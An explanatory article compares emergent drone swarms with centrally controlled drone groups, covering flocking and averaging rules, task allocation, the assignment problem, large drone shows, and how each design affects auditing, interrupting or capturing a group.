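# Emergent drone swarms and central mission controllers: who decides, and how each can be audited, stopped or captured

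## Drone groups and the ways to coordinate them

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a person aboard. Most drones fly alone, but a group can search a large area in parallel, keep working after a few members crash, or reach a target from several sides at once. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says such groups range from three drones to thousands and lists uses including planting seeds, tracking wildfires, finding missing people and replacing fireworks. Armed forces want drone groups for reconnaissance and for attacks that overwhelm air defenses.

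There are two basic ways to coordinate a group of drones. In an emergent swarm, each drone reacts to its neighbors and surroundings, and no drone or station directs the whole. With a central mission controller, one planner, on the ground or aboard a drone, gathers information from all the drones and gives each its task. Many real systems mix the two. The choice affects how well the group performs, who can explain what it did, who can stop it, and what an intruder would have to seize to control it.

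### What one drone does and what the group must settle

A quadcopter, the common four-rotor drone, stays level only because its onboard computer keeps correcting the speed of each rotor. It must also estimate its position, hold a course and avoid obstacles. Coppola, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles*, treat safe solo flight as the first step toward group flight. Each drone must then locate its neighbors, keep clear of them and exchange information with them. The method for locating neighbors limits how the drones can move relative to one another, and so limits which group behaviors a designer can use.

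Suppose a fire service sends twenty drones to map the edge of a wildfire. Someone or something must decide the goal (mapping the edge or looking for stranded people), the task assignment (which drone takes which stretch), the timing (which drones fly first, and which relieve them when batteries run low) and the spacing between drones. Decision authority is the power to make one of these choices and have the rest of the system carry it out.

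Designers can assign some tasks, even collision avoidance, either to each drone or to a central computer. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on very small drones, describes the Crazyswarm system, in which a ground computer coordinates up to 49 tiny quadcopters. The computer plans their paths and handles collision avoidance, and the drones fly to target positions they receive by radio. In decentralized designs, each drone estimates its own position, maps its surroundings and avoids its neighbors, using a processor that in one common model has 192 kilobytes of memory.

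### Four models of coordination

*Commanding the Swarm* (2015) sets out four models for coordinating drones, ordered from most to least centralized. Its author, Paul Scharre, was then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Later writers on military drones used his list.

Under centralized control, every drone reports to a central planner, which tasks each one individually. In the wildfire case, all twenty send their positions, battery levels and images to one computer, which works out twenty routes and transmits them. The planner has all this information in one place and can produce a good plan quickly. The drawback is the bandwidth needed to send every report and order over the radio link.

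Hierarchical control adds layers between the top controller and the individual drones. For example, four of the drones might each lead a squad. The top controller assigns each squad leader a hillside, and the leader divides it among the squad's members.

Drones that coordinate by consensus communicate with one another and settle on a solution by vote or auction. In a simple auction, each drone calculates a bid from the distance it would fly and the battery it would use to cover a stretch of the fire, then sends that bid to the others. The lowest bid wins. If every drone receives the same bids and applies the same rule, they all reach the same result without an auctioneer.

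In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the others, as birds in a flock do, without bids and sometimes without messages. Flocking rules are the best-known case. Scharre names two indirect channels. In co-observation, drones watch each other move. In stigmergy, they respond to changes that others have made in the environment, as termites do when they build. For example, a drone that sees a neighbor covering the ground to its left moves right, and the group covers the fire line without a plan. Such groups may need several rounds to settle on a good solution, and Scharre concedes that their specific actions are harder to predict.

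Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, sorts the four models into two categories. The centralized and hierarchical models have a central planner, while consensus and emergence have none. This division is useful, but "centralized" does not always mean that one machine is in charge. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) studies robots that sample their environment and vote on what they find. In its "centralized" version, every robot receives every other robot's vote, counts the votes itself and arrives at the same majority in a single step. In the "decentralized" version, robots pass opinions to nearby robots until all agree. "Centralized" in that study describes who has the information. It does not specify whether any single machine has authority over the rest, which an investigator or an attacker would want to know.

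Scharre did not expect designers to stick to one model. Emergent coordination might handle tactics between neighboring drones while a central agent assigns tasks to squads and people make the strategic choices. Newer designs combine models. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a proposal for search and rescue, has commanders for groups of drones, as a hierarchy would, but allocates tasks by competitive bidding with no central arbiter. Each group keeps its own copy of a shared task list, and the copies synchronize over time. Tasks from the human operator take priority over tasks the drones discover. In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) treat swarming as a mode that the group switches into and out of. The group follows a central planner while conditions allow, falls back on local rules when, for instance, jamming or an overloaded computer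 makes central planning impractical, and returns to the planner afterward.

### Command, control and coordination

Scharre's list combines things that can vary separately. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates them into three layers.

Command is what humans order the drones to do. It may be a low-level instruction ("go to this location and take some pictures"), a broader intent such as securing a perimeter, a choice from a menu of programmed behaviors, or a set of limits in space and time. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 microdrones released from aircraft in flight, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to set limits instead, by specifying a box of airspace in which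 the whole group would stay.

In this scheme, control means how the system distributes tasks after it receives an order. The order may go to one robot that acts as central controller, to several squad leaders, or to the whole group at once. In the third case, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call ensemble-level control, each drone works out how to act on the order. In a fourth architecture, behavioral control, every drone carries a library of programmed responses and the operator selects which one to run.

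Coordination is how the drones carry out their tasks among themselves. They can follow a leader, vote or bid, weigh the costs and rewards of possible actions against a common goal, or react to one another.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli keep the two centralized models from Scharre's scale in the control layer but move consensus and emergence down to the coordination layer. They add that any coordination method could in theory be combined with any control architecture. For example, a group might take its tasks from a single controller while its drones keep their spacing by reacting locally. Such a group is centralized for some decisions and not for others, so it makes sense to consider each decision separately.

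### The dispute over the word "swarm"

People who work on drone groups do not agree on what a swarm is. The UNIDIR study uses a loose working definition of robots that coordinate their actions toward a goal, which a centrally directed group can meet. Many roboticists call a centrally directed group a multi-robot system and reserve "swarm" for groups with no central planner. Verbruggen reports this usage but includes both kinds because discussions of political strategy conventionally do. GAO's definition is looser still and includes drones that fly preprogrammed paths.

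Bates and Quick (2025) give one of the stricter definitions of a swarm in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*. They require a group that shares one picture of the situation and decides jointly, with no single point of failure. This excludes light shows, teams that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one operator. They say they have not seen such a swarm anywhere. Bates runs a startup that licenses the kind of software the article urges the Pentagon to buy, so the narrow definition also helps sell its product. Still, their complaint that the military uses the term loosely has support elsewhere. Robert Tollast writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, that current technology is best described as one operator running multiple platforms.

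*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) gives the example of a light show in which hundreds of drones form the image of a bird. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the coordination works, while biologists and psychologists tend not to, because they look at the process behind the image. Vega and Nowzari also define a swarm by how the group behavior comes about, which spectators cannot see. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, and an external computer commanded every one of them. Drones negotiating with each other could have made the same shapes. An inspector who wants to know where the decisions came from needs the software and the records, because film of the flight cannot show this.

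### The largest groups have a central controller

Gábor Vásárhelyi, a physicist at Eötvös University in Budapest, worked for years on drones that coordinate like flocking birds. His team flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters outdoors under decentralized control and simulated up to 5,000. These flights seem to contradict the claim that nobody has built a swarm, unless a swarm must have the shared picture that Bates and Quick require. In *Drone Swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) admits he "blindly" believed that decentralization was the only future. The team founded a company in 2015 to meet the interest in its work, but large-scale demand for autonomous swarms never came. Customers wanted drone shows instead, and the company now develops software for them.

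The largest drone groups anyone has flown, in shows and in military operations, are centrally controlled, although most scientists, in Vásárhelyi's account, pictured future swarms organizing themselves like bees. According to DroneXL (2026), the Chinese manufacturer EHang flew 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer on February 3, 2026; about 25 failed to lift off. A show in Sichuan raised the record to 33,615 on May 20. Its entry in Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* uses the phrase "distributed control", which doesn't show how much each drone decided for itself.

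Vásárhelyi gives several reasons for using a central planner. It makes flights repeatable, easier to test and certify, and easier to investigate when something goes wrong. The drones can also be simpler and cheaper. Operators are used to having full command of a single drone and do not want to give that up. The drawback is that the central planner is a single point of failure.

These records are weaker evidence for central control than their size suggests, because a light show has a fixed script, a prepared site and usually no enemy, all of which suit a central planner. Military buyers have to plan for the opposite conditions. In March 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) described a Pentagon solicitation for drones with decentralized control, so that losing one system would not disable the rest, and "minimal operator intervention". The drones also had to stay under "meaningful human command". Vásárhelyi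 prefers a hybrid that keeps as much central control as possible and decentralizes only where that clearly helps, as with last-moment collision avoidance.

### Misaligned control, audit, interruption and capture

A misaligned controller is a planner, model or person that directs drones toward goals that those entitled to command them did not set and would reject. Suppose a fire service wants to find stranded people, but its planning software is designed to maximize the area covered per hour. The software keeps the drones over open grassland, where they fly fast, and away from the wooded valley where the people are. This can happen even if nobody has broken into the system and every drone is working properly.

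Auditing a group means checking before a mission what it will do, or establishing afterward what it decided and why. For example, an engineer might check beforehand whether any drone can enter the helicopters' corridor, or an investigator might work out afterward why a drone entered it.

Interrupting a group means halting or redirecting it during the mission by a legitimate order. For example, the fire commander might order all twenty drones to land because a water bomber is coming in.

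Capture means that one actor gains control of the whole group's behavior against the wishes of its legitimate commanders. A thief who uses the ground station's password to fly away all twenty drones has captured the group, but netting one drone doesn't count as capture. Capture and misalignment can overlap, but software can be misaligned without capturing the group. The software that prefers grassland is misaligned from the start, but it has not captured the group as long as the commander can overrule it.

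A design that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the four control architectures on five attributes, including predictability, resilience, and the operator's influence over behavior during the mission. No architecture ranked best on all five. Centralized control, for example, was more predictable but less resilient than ensemble-level control. The rankings are relative judgments based on interviews and literature, not measurements. "Resilience" here means carrying on despite failed drones or lost communications, and does not cover how hard the group would be to take over.

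Ease of audit conflicts fairly directly with resistance to capture. *Whose Decision Was It?* (Burak Oktenli, Lieber Institute, 2026) considers strike groups in which one lead drone coordinates the others. Responsibility is easy to locate because the decision is made in one place, but anyone who compromises or misleads the leader passes the error on to every follower. Scharre argued in 2015 that if a swarm has no central controller, an opponent could hijack parts of it but never the whole.

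Interruption depends on whether the stop order reaches the drones and whether they act on it. A central controller already has a link to every drone, so the order can be sent over those links. If a link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behavior, the action its programmers set for that case, such as landing or carrying on. If the order can reach the drones only through the central planner, a misaligned planner could fail to pass it on. An emergent swarm has no central controller, so the order has to be broadcast to the drones or passed from neighbor to neighbor.

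## How local rules produce group behavior

In an emergent swarm, every drone follows local rules, which are instructions it can carry out using only its own state, its sensors and messages from nearby drones. No part of the program describes the flock or search line that people see from the ground.

### One control cycle

A drone repeats a short cycle, often several times a second. It first reads its own position and velocity (speed and direction), usually from satellite navigation, and gets the same data for its neighbors from its cameras or their radio messages. It then applies its rules to this data to calculate a desired velocity, and the flight controller adjusts the rotors to approach that velocity. Last, the drone broadcasts its new position and velocity, which its neighbors use in their next cycle.

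Suppose two drones in the wildfire search are eight meters apart and their rule sets the spacing at ten. In one cycle, each adds a little velocity away from the other, without either ordering the other to move. By the next cycle the gap is nine meters, so the correction is smaller, and after a few more cycles they fly side by side at about the right distance.

Vásárhelyi explains that drones in decentralized groups often broadcast messages without receiving acknowledgment, because this keeps delays short. Each drone then has to infer whether its neighbors received a message. Some designs don't use radio. In Schildbach's (2025) *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, each robot measures the others with its own sensors and follows rules that all of them received before the mission. Drivers similarly pass each other safely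 by following traffic rules without talking.

### Three rules for a flock

The best-known local rules come from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate flocks without scripting the path of every bird. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), he simulated birds, or "boids", that avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity and stay close to them. Engineers now call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion.

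For a drone, an engineer can write the rules as velocities and add them up:

new velocity = current velocity + a × separation + b × alignment + c × cohesion

Separation points away from neighbors that are too close. Alignment is the neighbors' average velocity minus the drone's own. Cohesion points from the drone toward its neighbors' average position. The designer chooses the weights a, b and c.

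In one example, a drone is flying north at 5 meters per second. One neighbor is 4 meters to its east and another is 20 meters to its east, both flying north at 7 meters per second. If drones should keep 10 meters apart, the nearer neighbor is 6 meters too close, so separation is 6 to the west. Alignment is 2 to the north because the neighbors are flying 2 meters per second faster. Their average position is 12 meters east, so cohesion is 12 to the east. With weights of 0.5 for separation, 0.5 for alignment and 0.1 for cohesion, the drone gets a push of 3 to the west, 1 to the north and 1.2 to the east. It now flies north at 6 meters per second while drifting west at 1.8, which widens the gap to the nearer neighbor and brings its northward speed closer to the pair's.

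Reynolds's own program used accelerations, and a weighted average of them worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight but failed in emergencies. If one rule pushes a boid left around a wall and another pushes it right, the pushes cancel and the boid flies into the wall. Averaging can also steer a boid into a building on a street grid lined with skyscrapers, where north and east may both be clear but northeast is blocked. Reynolds therefore set a fixed limit on each boid's total acceleration and allocated it to the rules in order of priority, starting with collision avoidance. In an emergency, the boid reaches the limit before the program gets to cohesion, and it briefly leaves the flock.

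The rules also depend on each boid having a limited view. In an earlier version, every boid steered toward the center of the entire flock, and a scattered flock would converge on that point all at once. When boids steered only toward nearby flockmates, the flock could split around an obstacle. Reynolds notes that a flock following a designated leader cannot split this way.

### How a shared heading appears

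Physicists reduced flocking to a single rule. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed. At each step, a particle takes the average heading of all particles within a fixed radius, itself included, and adds a random error:

new heading = average heading nearby + random error between −η/2 and +η/2

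The number η (eta) sets the amount of noise, which for a drone might represent gusts or a faulty compass. Vicsek and colleagues measured order by adding up all the velocities as arrows and dividing the length of the result by the length it would have if every particle flew the same way. The measure is 1 when all headings match and close to 0 when they are random.

The particles started with random headings, which stayed disordered when there was a lot of noise. When the researchers lowered the noise, η, at a fixed density, a common heading appeared below a threshold they estimated at about 2.9 radians for very large groups. At that level, the error can still turn a particle by up to 83 degrees either way, so a flock can form even when its members steer badly. Density also matters. With very little noise, 300 particles took one common heading in a crowded box but formed separate groups going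 in different directions in a much larger one.

The rule favors no particular direction. The common heading depends on the starting positions and the noise, so another run would give a different one. A flock that follows only this rule will end up flying in a common direction, but a fire service could not choose that direction.

Vicsek and colleagues found that order grows gradually as noise falls below the threshold. Grégoire and Chaté simulated many more particles and concluded that the change is abrupt, according to *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009). If they are right, a flock flying near the threshold could lose its common heading after a small increase in wind or sensor error. Far below the threshold, the heading is stable either way.

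*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights with ten drones that each react to only a few influential neighbors. By changing the strength of alignment and attraction, the researchers made the group switch sharply between milling about together and traveling in one direction. The group responded best to outside disturbances when it operated close to this transition, which may be a reason to fly near it.

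### Agreement by averaging

Drones can use the same arithmetic to agree on an altitude, a speed or a time to turn back. Each drone i holds a number x_i and moves it toward the numbers its neighbors hold:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + e × sum over neighbors j of (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

Here t counts the steps, and e is a small positive number that sets how far a drone moves in each one. Suppose four drones fly in a line and each hears only the drones directly next to it. Drones 1 to 3 plan to fly at 40 meters. Drone 4 sees a power line and plans to fly at 80. With e = 0.25, their planned altitudes change as follows:

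| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Step 1 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Step 2 | 40 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 65 |
| Step 3 | 40.625 | 44.375 | 53.125 | 61.875 |

In the first step, drone 3 has one neighbor at 40 and one at 80. The differences add up to 40, a quarter of that is 10, and its number rises to 50. The sum of the four numbers stays at 200 because each exchange between neighbors raises one number by as much as it lowers the other. All four therefore approach the average, 50 meters, although no drone receives all four numbers or calculates their average.

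The example also shows two weaknesses. Information spreads only one neighbor per step, so drone 1 doesn't react to the power line until step 3, and all four drones take 18 steps to come within a meter of 50. Averaging also dilutes information. Drone 4 had a good reason to fly at 80 meters, but the update gives its altitude no special weight and pulls it down to 50. If drone 4 had stayed at 80 instead of averaging, the others would have climbed to 80 too, which is useful if drone 4 is right but dangerous if it is faulty or hostile.

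A larger e makes the altitudes settle faster, but only up to a point. With e = 1, drone 3 would go from 40 meters to 80 in the first step and to 0, the ground, in the second. For this line of four, the altitudes settle only if e stays below about 0.59. The limit depends on which drones are neighbors, and that changes as they move.

### How a mission enters the rules

Flocking and averaging rules don't set a destination, so designers add one. Reynolds used a "migratory urge", a fourth term that pulls each boid toward a target point or direction. The animator's script sent the target to all boids, and each stored a copy. To lead the flock along a path, the animator moved the target a little ahead of the flock. The boids still worked out their spacing and way around obstacles locally.

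A virtual leader also steers the flock, using the existing rules. It is a drone that exists only in software, as a position and velocity, and the real drones treat it as one more neighbor. If the virtual leader moves along the fire line at 5 meters per second, alignment and cohesion make the flock follow it.

The target need not be on every drone. Balázs, Vásárhelyi and Vicsek (2020), in *Adaptive leadership overcomes persistence–responsivity trade-off in flocking*, describe an earlier model by Couzin and others in which only some members know where to go. Each member mixes its neighbors' average direction with its own preferred one:

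new direction = (1 − w) × neighbors' average + w × preferred direction

The weight w that a member gives its own information ranges from 0 for an uninformed member, which only follows its neighbors, to 1 for a fully informed member, which ignores them. Uninformed members average over all their neighbors, informed or not, so they can end up going the right way without any signal that marks a leader.

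A digital pheromone is a software version of stigmergy that stores the mission in a map, using numbers in place of an ant's scent trail. Each drone keeps a map divided into squares, with a number for each square. When a drone searches a square, it raises the number and broadcasts the change, and the number then shrinks over time. If the rule sends drones toward squares with low numbers, they spread out over unsearched ground and return to each square after its mark has faded. If the rule sends them toward high numbers instead, a drone that spots smoke could mark the square and others would gather there. Because each drone holds its own copy of the map, lost messages can leave two drones with different maps and send them both to the same square.

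In all these methods, the drones settle the details of their flight among themselves, but somebody outside the flock has chosen the target, the leader's path or the meaning of a mark.

### Sharing tasks without a planner

Flocking rules set spacing and heading but do not assign jobs. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, uses fading marks to assign them. The simulated drones must form a picture, such as a star made of 34 positions. They have no planner, do not know how many drones are flying and receive no notice when one crashes. For a fire service, the positions could be observation points around the fire.

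Before the flight, each drone receives a list of positions, ranked so that any number of them, taken from the top, are spread evenly over the picture. If only 17 of 34 drones survive, they can fill the top 17 positions and draw a coarser star without having to count how many are left.

A drone without a position picks one at random, with better odds for positions that are close, highly ranked and unclaimed. It writes its claim into a table that it broadcasts, and it renews the claim at every tick, which is one round of radio exchange, decision and movement. Neighbors merge the table into their own and broadcast the result, so claims spread beyond the range of any one radio. Horaira calls the claims pheromone, although ants follow scent trails and these drones avoid claimed positions.

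A claim loses strength unless its owner renews it:

strength = starting strength × 2^(−age / half-life)

In one tuned version, claims have a half-life of about 18 ticks. If its owner stops renewing it, a full-strength claim falls to a twentieth of its strength after 79 ticks, or about eight seconds at ten ticks per second. Once the claim drops below a twentieth, a drone in a less important position may move into the vacant position.

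Surviving drones can tell that a drone is lost when its claims expire. A crashed drone cannot report the crash, but it stops renewing its claims. Other drones may still pass on old copies, but every copy carries the time of the owner's last renewal, so passing it on does not delay its expiry. Horaira proves that a dead drone's claims expire in every surviving drone's table within a fixed time, whatever the radio conditions.

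Two drones out of contact may claim the same position. When they exchange tables, a recently renewed claim beats a stale one, and a clearly stronger claim beats a weaker one. If the strengths are similar, the closer drone wins, and if the distances are also equal, the drone with the lower identification number wins. Both drones apply the same test to the two claims, so they agree on which one must leave. The proof assumes that the two drones hear each other. If messages get through in only one direction, both may briefly keep the position or both may give it up.

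A shorter half-life frees a lost drone's position sooner, but it also makes the group treat a working drone as lost if interference blocks its messages for a few seconds. Another drone may then fly to the working drone's position.

Horaira removed parts of the method to find out which of them mattered. When the drones didn't pass on their tables, they never completed the picture. Without fading, they took much longer and often failed under bad conditions. The random choice of positions, the most recognizable feature of ant-inspired algorithms, proved unnecessary. A version that always picked the best-scoring position did at least as well when most conditions were unfavorable. So far, these results come only from two-dimensional simulations with no wind, in which the drones know exactly where nearby drones are.

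### From simulation to outdoor flocks

Real drones have slow radios, imprecise positioning and limited acceleration. Vásárhelyi's team, which includes Vicsek, adapted flocking rules to these limits. Ten drones flew using an early version, but their paths swung back and forth even in a simple circular area, and the method did not work above 4 meters per second.

*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes flights of 30 quadcopters at the same altitude in a square area 200 to 260 meters wide. Each drone calculated its own movements on an onboard computer from satellite positions and radio messages. No leader or ground station sent control commands. Each drone's desired velocity was again the sum of a cruising speed in its current direction, repulsion from close neighbors, alignment, and terms for walls and obstacles.

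Virtual walls kept the flock together, as it had no cohesion rule. At each wall, the software placed an imaginary drone flying inward, and real drones that came close matched its velocity and turned back.

The main change was to the alignment rule, which earlier models applied within a fixed radius. Vásárhelyi and colleagues instead calculated the largest speed difference two drones could eliminate by braking within the distance between them, and the rule corrected only the excess above that limit. Drones could therefore fly at quite different speeds when far apart but had to match almost exactly when close.

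The model had 11 adjustable numbers, such as the strength and range of repulsion. An evolutionary algorithm tuned them by repeatedly testing combinations, keeping the better ones and varying them. Each tuning run tested 15,000 combinations in ten-minute simulated flights of 100 drones, which took two to six days on a supercomputer. Speed, matched velocities and a connected flock raised a combination's score, and collisions lowered it. Gentle repulsion over a long distance worked better than the strong, short-range repulsion the researchers had expected. The tuned settings also allowed an occasional collision in exchange for a denser flock. Collisions were unacceptable with real drones, so the team raised the repulsion by hand before flying.

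The flock flew without collisions at 4, 6 and 8 meters per second for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, in winds of up to about 40 kilometers per hour. The closest pairs stayed roughly 5 to 15 meters apart, with position errors of 2 to 3 meters. The flock also formed patterns that were not in the rules. In one flight at 4 meters per second, it bounced back and forth between the corners of the square, and in another at 8 meters per second, it settled into a circle.

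These flights also exposed the slow spread of information shown in the four-drone example. Balázs and colleagues describe it as a major problem of flocks that work by averaging. A drone's neighbors cannot tell whether it turned because it detected an obstacle or was pushed sideways by a gust. If they react strongly, every gust disturbs the flock, but if they react weakly, the flock responds late to obstacles.

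Balázs and colleagues had drones signal when a turn is deliberate. Each drone has a value between 0 and 1, called its "will", and neighbors give more weight to a drone whose value is high. A drone that detects an obstacle therefore briefly leads those around it, then goes back to following. When the team turned a single drone in the middle of a simulated flock, the rest reacted faster than under the standard rules. The flock also held its course when there was nothing to react to. The team then demonstrated the method on 52 real drones. Because drones using this method act on what a neighbor reports about itself, a faulty or hostile drone has more influence than it would under plain averaging.

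### What goes wrong

Oscillation comes from correcting too much or too late. In an early version of Reynolds's model, the pull between boids grew with distance, like a spring, and the flock bounced. Making the forces weaken with distance calmed it. Delay is the larger problem for real drones. If a message is one second old and its sender flies at 8 meters per second, the sender may be 8 meters from its reported position. Two drones that keep correcting for each other's old positions can swing back and forth without settling. Vásárhelyi and colleagues strengthened alignment for the outdoor flights to damp these swings, but this made the flock slower to respond.

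Deadlock happens when the rules leave a drone with no useful move. Reynolds gives the example of a boid that flies straight at an obstacle whose repulsion pushes straight back. The boid slows down, but nothing turns it to one side. In Horaira's simulation, two drones can block each other face to face, so a drone that makes no progress for more than six ticks moves sideways for a while. Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018), in *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones*, consider autonomous traffic much harder than flocking because drones with separate destinations are more prone to conflict than members of a flock, which head the same way and come into conflict only near walls and obstacles.

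Crowding can also defeat the safety rules. Horaira's drones pass every planned move through a filter that keeps each drone on its own side of the halfway line between it and any close neighbor, with a margin for error. Two drones cannot collide as long as a permitted move exists, but in a dense jam there may be none, and the filter then picks the least bad move. Drones overlapped slightly in 5 of more than 21,000 simulated runs, and four of those were jams in groups of 150 or 300.

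Larger groups also behave in ways that small ones do not. When a big flock reaches a wall, the drones at the front turn while those behind keep coming, and the gaps shrink as they do in a panicking crowd. Vásárhelyi and colleagues, who flew 30 drones outdoors and simulated up to 1,000, warn that this pressure could become dangerous in very large flocks. Obstacles inside the area can help by breaking up the flock before it reaches the wall. Radio traffic also increases with group size. In Horaira's simulation, each drone heard about 10 neighbors in a group of 20 and 37 in a group of 300, and every neighbor sent a table that got longer as the picture grew. Vásárhelyi counts scaling among the hardest problems for decentralized swarms, although people often say they scale easily because no central computer can become overloaded.

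Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that there seems to be no general method for relating individual rules to the group behavior a designer wants. A designer who wants drones to surround a fire cannot derive the drones' rules from that goal. Designers usually guess at rules, simulate them, adjust the numbers and try again, and the result may hold only for the conditions in the simulation. Horaira tuned one version on two shapes under the milder conditions. Under the harshest conditions, drones using that version never formed the heart, one of those two shapes, although drones using the original hand-picked numbers usually did.

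Mathematicians can prove that local rules have certain properties. The averaging update converges if e is small enough and messages link all the drones. Schildbach proves that robots following the traffic-style rules never collide if they are identical, share a synchronized clock and measure each other's positions exactly. But each of these proofs covers only one property. Drones that never collide can still circle the wrong hillside, so engineers still have to test whether the flock will do its job.

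## How a central mission controller directs every drone

A central mission controller starts with the goal, such as photographing the whole fire line by noon, and calculates what each drone has to do. The designer of an emergent swarm instead writes rules and then tests what group behavior they produce. As Vásárhelyi explains, a central controller can prepare the flight before takeoff or adapt it on the way. Central controllers are typically used for surveying, inspection, farming and drone shows.

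### The planning loop

The loop starts with telemetry, the status reports that each drone sends by radio. In the wildfire search, all twenty drones might report their position, speed, battery level and any faults once a second.

The planner merges these reports into a common picture, a single record of where every drone is, which stretches of the fire line the group has photographed and which airspace is closed. Everything the planner does afterward depends on this record, so if the record puts a drone on the wrong side of a ridge, the planner will plan from that wrong position.

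Next, the planner assigns drones to tasks. It then works out each drone's trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point. For example, a path might lead from the road over a bridge to the ridge. The trajectory would also specify that the drone is over the bridge at 10:42:15, flying at a speed its motors can manage.

The planner uses those times to check for conflicts. Two drones can safely use the same point a minute apart, so it looks for pairs that would be too close at the same moment. Twenty drones make 190 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Software for large groups can reduce the number of comparisons by dividing the sky into cells and comparing only drones in the same or adjoining cells. When the planner finds a conflict, it can delay one drone, change its altitude or reroute it. It then has to check again, because the new trajectory may conflict with a third drone's.

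The planner uploads the trajectories by radio, either whole or a few points at a time. A drone that holds its whole trajectory can keep flying when it loses radio contact, but it may be following a plan that the controller has since replaced. A drone that holds only the next few points soon runs out of instructions if it loses contact.

During the flight, the planner compares telemetry from the group with the plan. Each drone's own flight controller corrects small deviations. The planner handles larger changes, such as a headwind draining a battery early, a drone crashing, or a caller reporting people in a valley, by updating the common picture and returning to the assignment step. If it replans too readily and two drones suit a task about equally well, it can swap them with each small change in the wind, so that neither reaches the task. One remedy is a penalty for changing an assignment,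 so that the planner swaps drones only when the gain exceeds the penalty.

### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the matching step the assignment problem. Let c_ij be the cost of giving task j to drone i, and let x_ij be 1 if the plan makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. The planner has to

minimize the sum over all i and j of c_ij × x_ij

with exactly one task for each drone and one drone for each task.

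Suppose two drones have to photograph two areas, and cost means distance flown. Area B lies beyond a village. Drone 1 may fly over it, but drone 2 is a heavier model and has to take a long way around. The permitted routes have these lengths:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 1 km | 2 km |
| Drone 2 | 2 km | 10 km |

The best plan sends drone 1 to area B and drone 2 to area A, for a total of 4 kilometers. An obvious alternative is to match the nearest pair first, which sends drone 1 to A and leaves drone 2 with B, for a total of 11 kilometers. Compared with nearest-first matching, the best plan adds one kilometer to drone 1's flight and takes eight off drone 2's. If the way around the village were 100 kilometers long, the drones would fly 101 kilometers under nearest-first matching and still only 4 under the best plan.

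A simple auction can make the same mistake. If the drones auction area A first, drone 1 wins it with a bid of 1 and drone 2 has to take B. If they auction area B first, drone 1 wins it with a bid of 2, and the drones reach the best plan by luck. Auctions in which bids rise over several rounds can reach the best plan or come very close to it, but they require more messages.

With two drones there are two plans to compare, but with twenty there are about 2.4 quintillion. The Hungarian method, which dates from the 1950s, finds the best plan without trying them all. Every plan uses exactly one entry from each row of the cost table, so subtracting the same number from a whole row lowers the total of every plan equally and doesn't change which plan is best. The same is true of columns. In the example, subtracting 1 from drone 1's row and 2 from drone 2's leaves 0 and 1 in the first row and 0 and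 8 in the second. Subtracting 1 from area B's column turns the 1 and the 8 into 0 and 7. Sending drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A now totals 0, and since no entry is negative, no plan can total less. The three subtractions add up to 4, the length of the best plan in kilometers.

Larger tables need more rounds, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones. Twenty drones require on the order of 8,000 steps, which any computer finishes almost at once.

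Real missions rarely fit the one-drone, one-task rule exactly, but planners can often adjust the table. If there are more drones than tasks, the planner adds dummy tasks with zero cost, and the drones assigned to them stay on the ground. If a task needs a thermal camera, drones without one get a very high cost for it. The problem becomes much harder when each drone has to visit several places, because the order of the visits matters too. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best set of routes, so planners settle for good ones.

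Someone also has to choose what the planner should minimize. Suppose one plan has flights of 1 and 6 kilometers and another has two flights of 4. The first has the lower total, 7 kilometers against 8, but the last drone arrives sooner under the second. A fire service looking for stranded people would probably want the second. A correctly working planner set to minimize total distance will always choose the first.

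### Drone shows

Drone shows are the largest working example of central control. Their organizers can do nearly all the planning before takeoff, because the drones' task is to fly to points in a picture and the choreographer already knows every point.

The show over Hefei in February 2026 included lanterns and decorative window patterns, according to UAS Vision's *Record-Breaking Drone Show*, which reprints a Guinness World Records account. Between pictures, every drone has to move to a new point, and any drone can take any point. This is the assignment problem again, with 22,580 drones. Solving it exactly with the Hungarian method would take very roughly 11.5 trillion steps, or about three hours on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A three-hour delay would ruin a wildfire search, but a show designer can run the calculation overnight or use a faster approximate method.

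A good assignment also prevents some conflicts. If two straight paths cross, swapping the two destinations shortens the total distance, so the plan with the shortest total has no crossing paths. Drones can still pass too close to each other, and a group this size has about 255 million pairs. The software can check every pair and simulate the flight before the show, then repeat both steps after every change.

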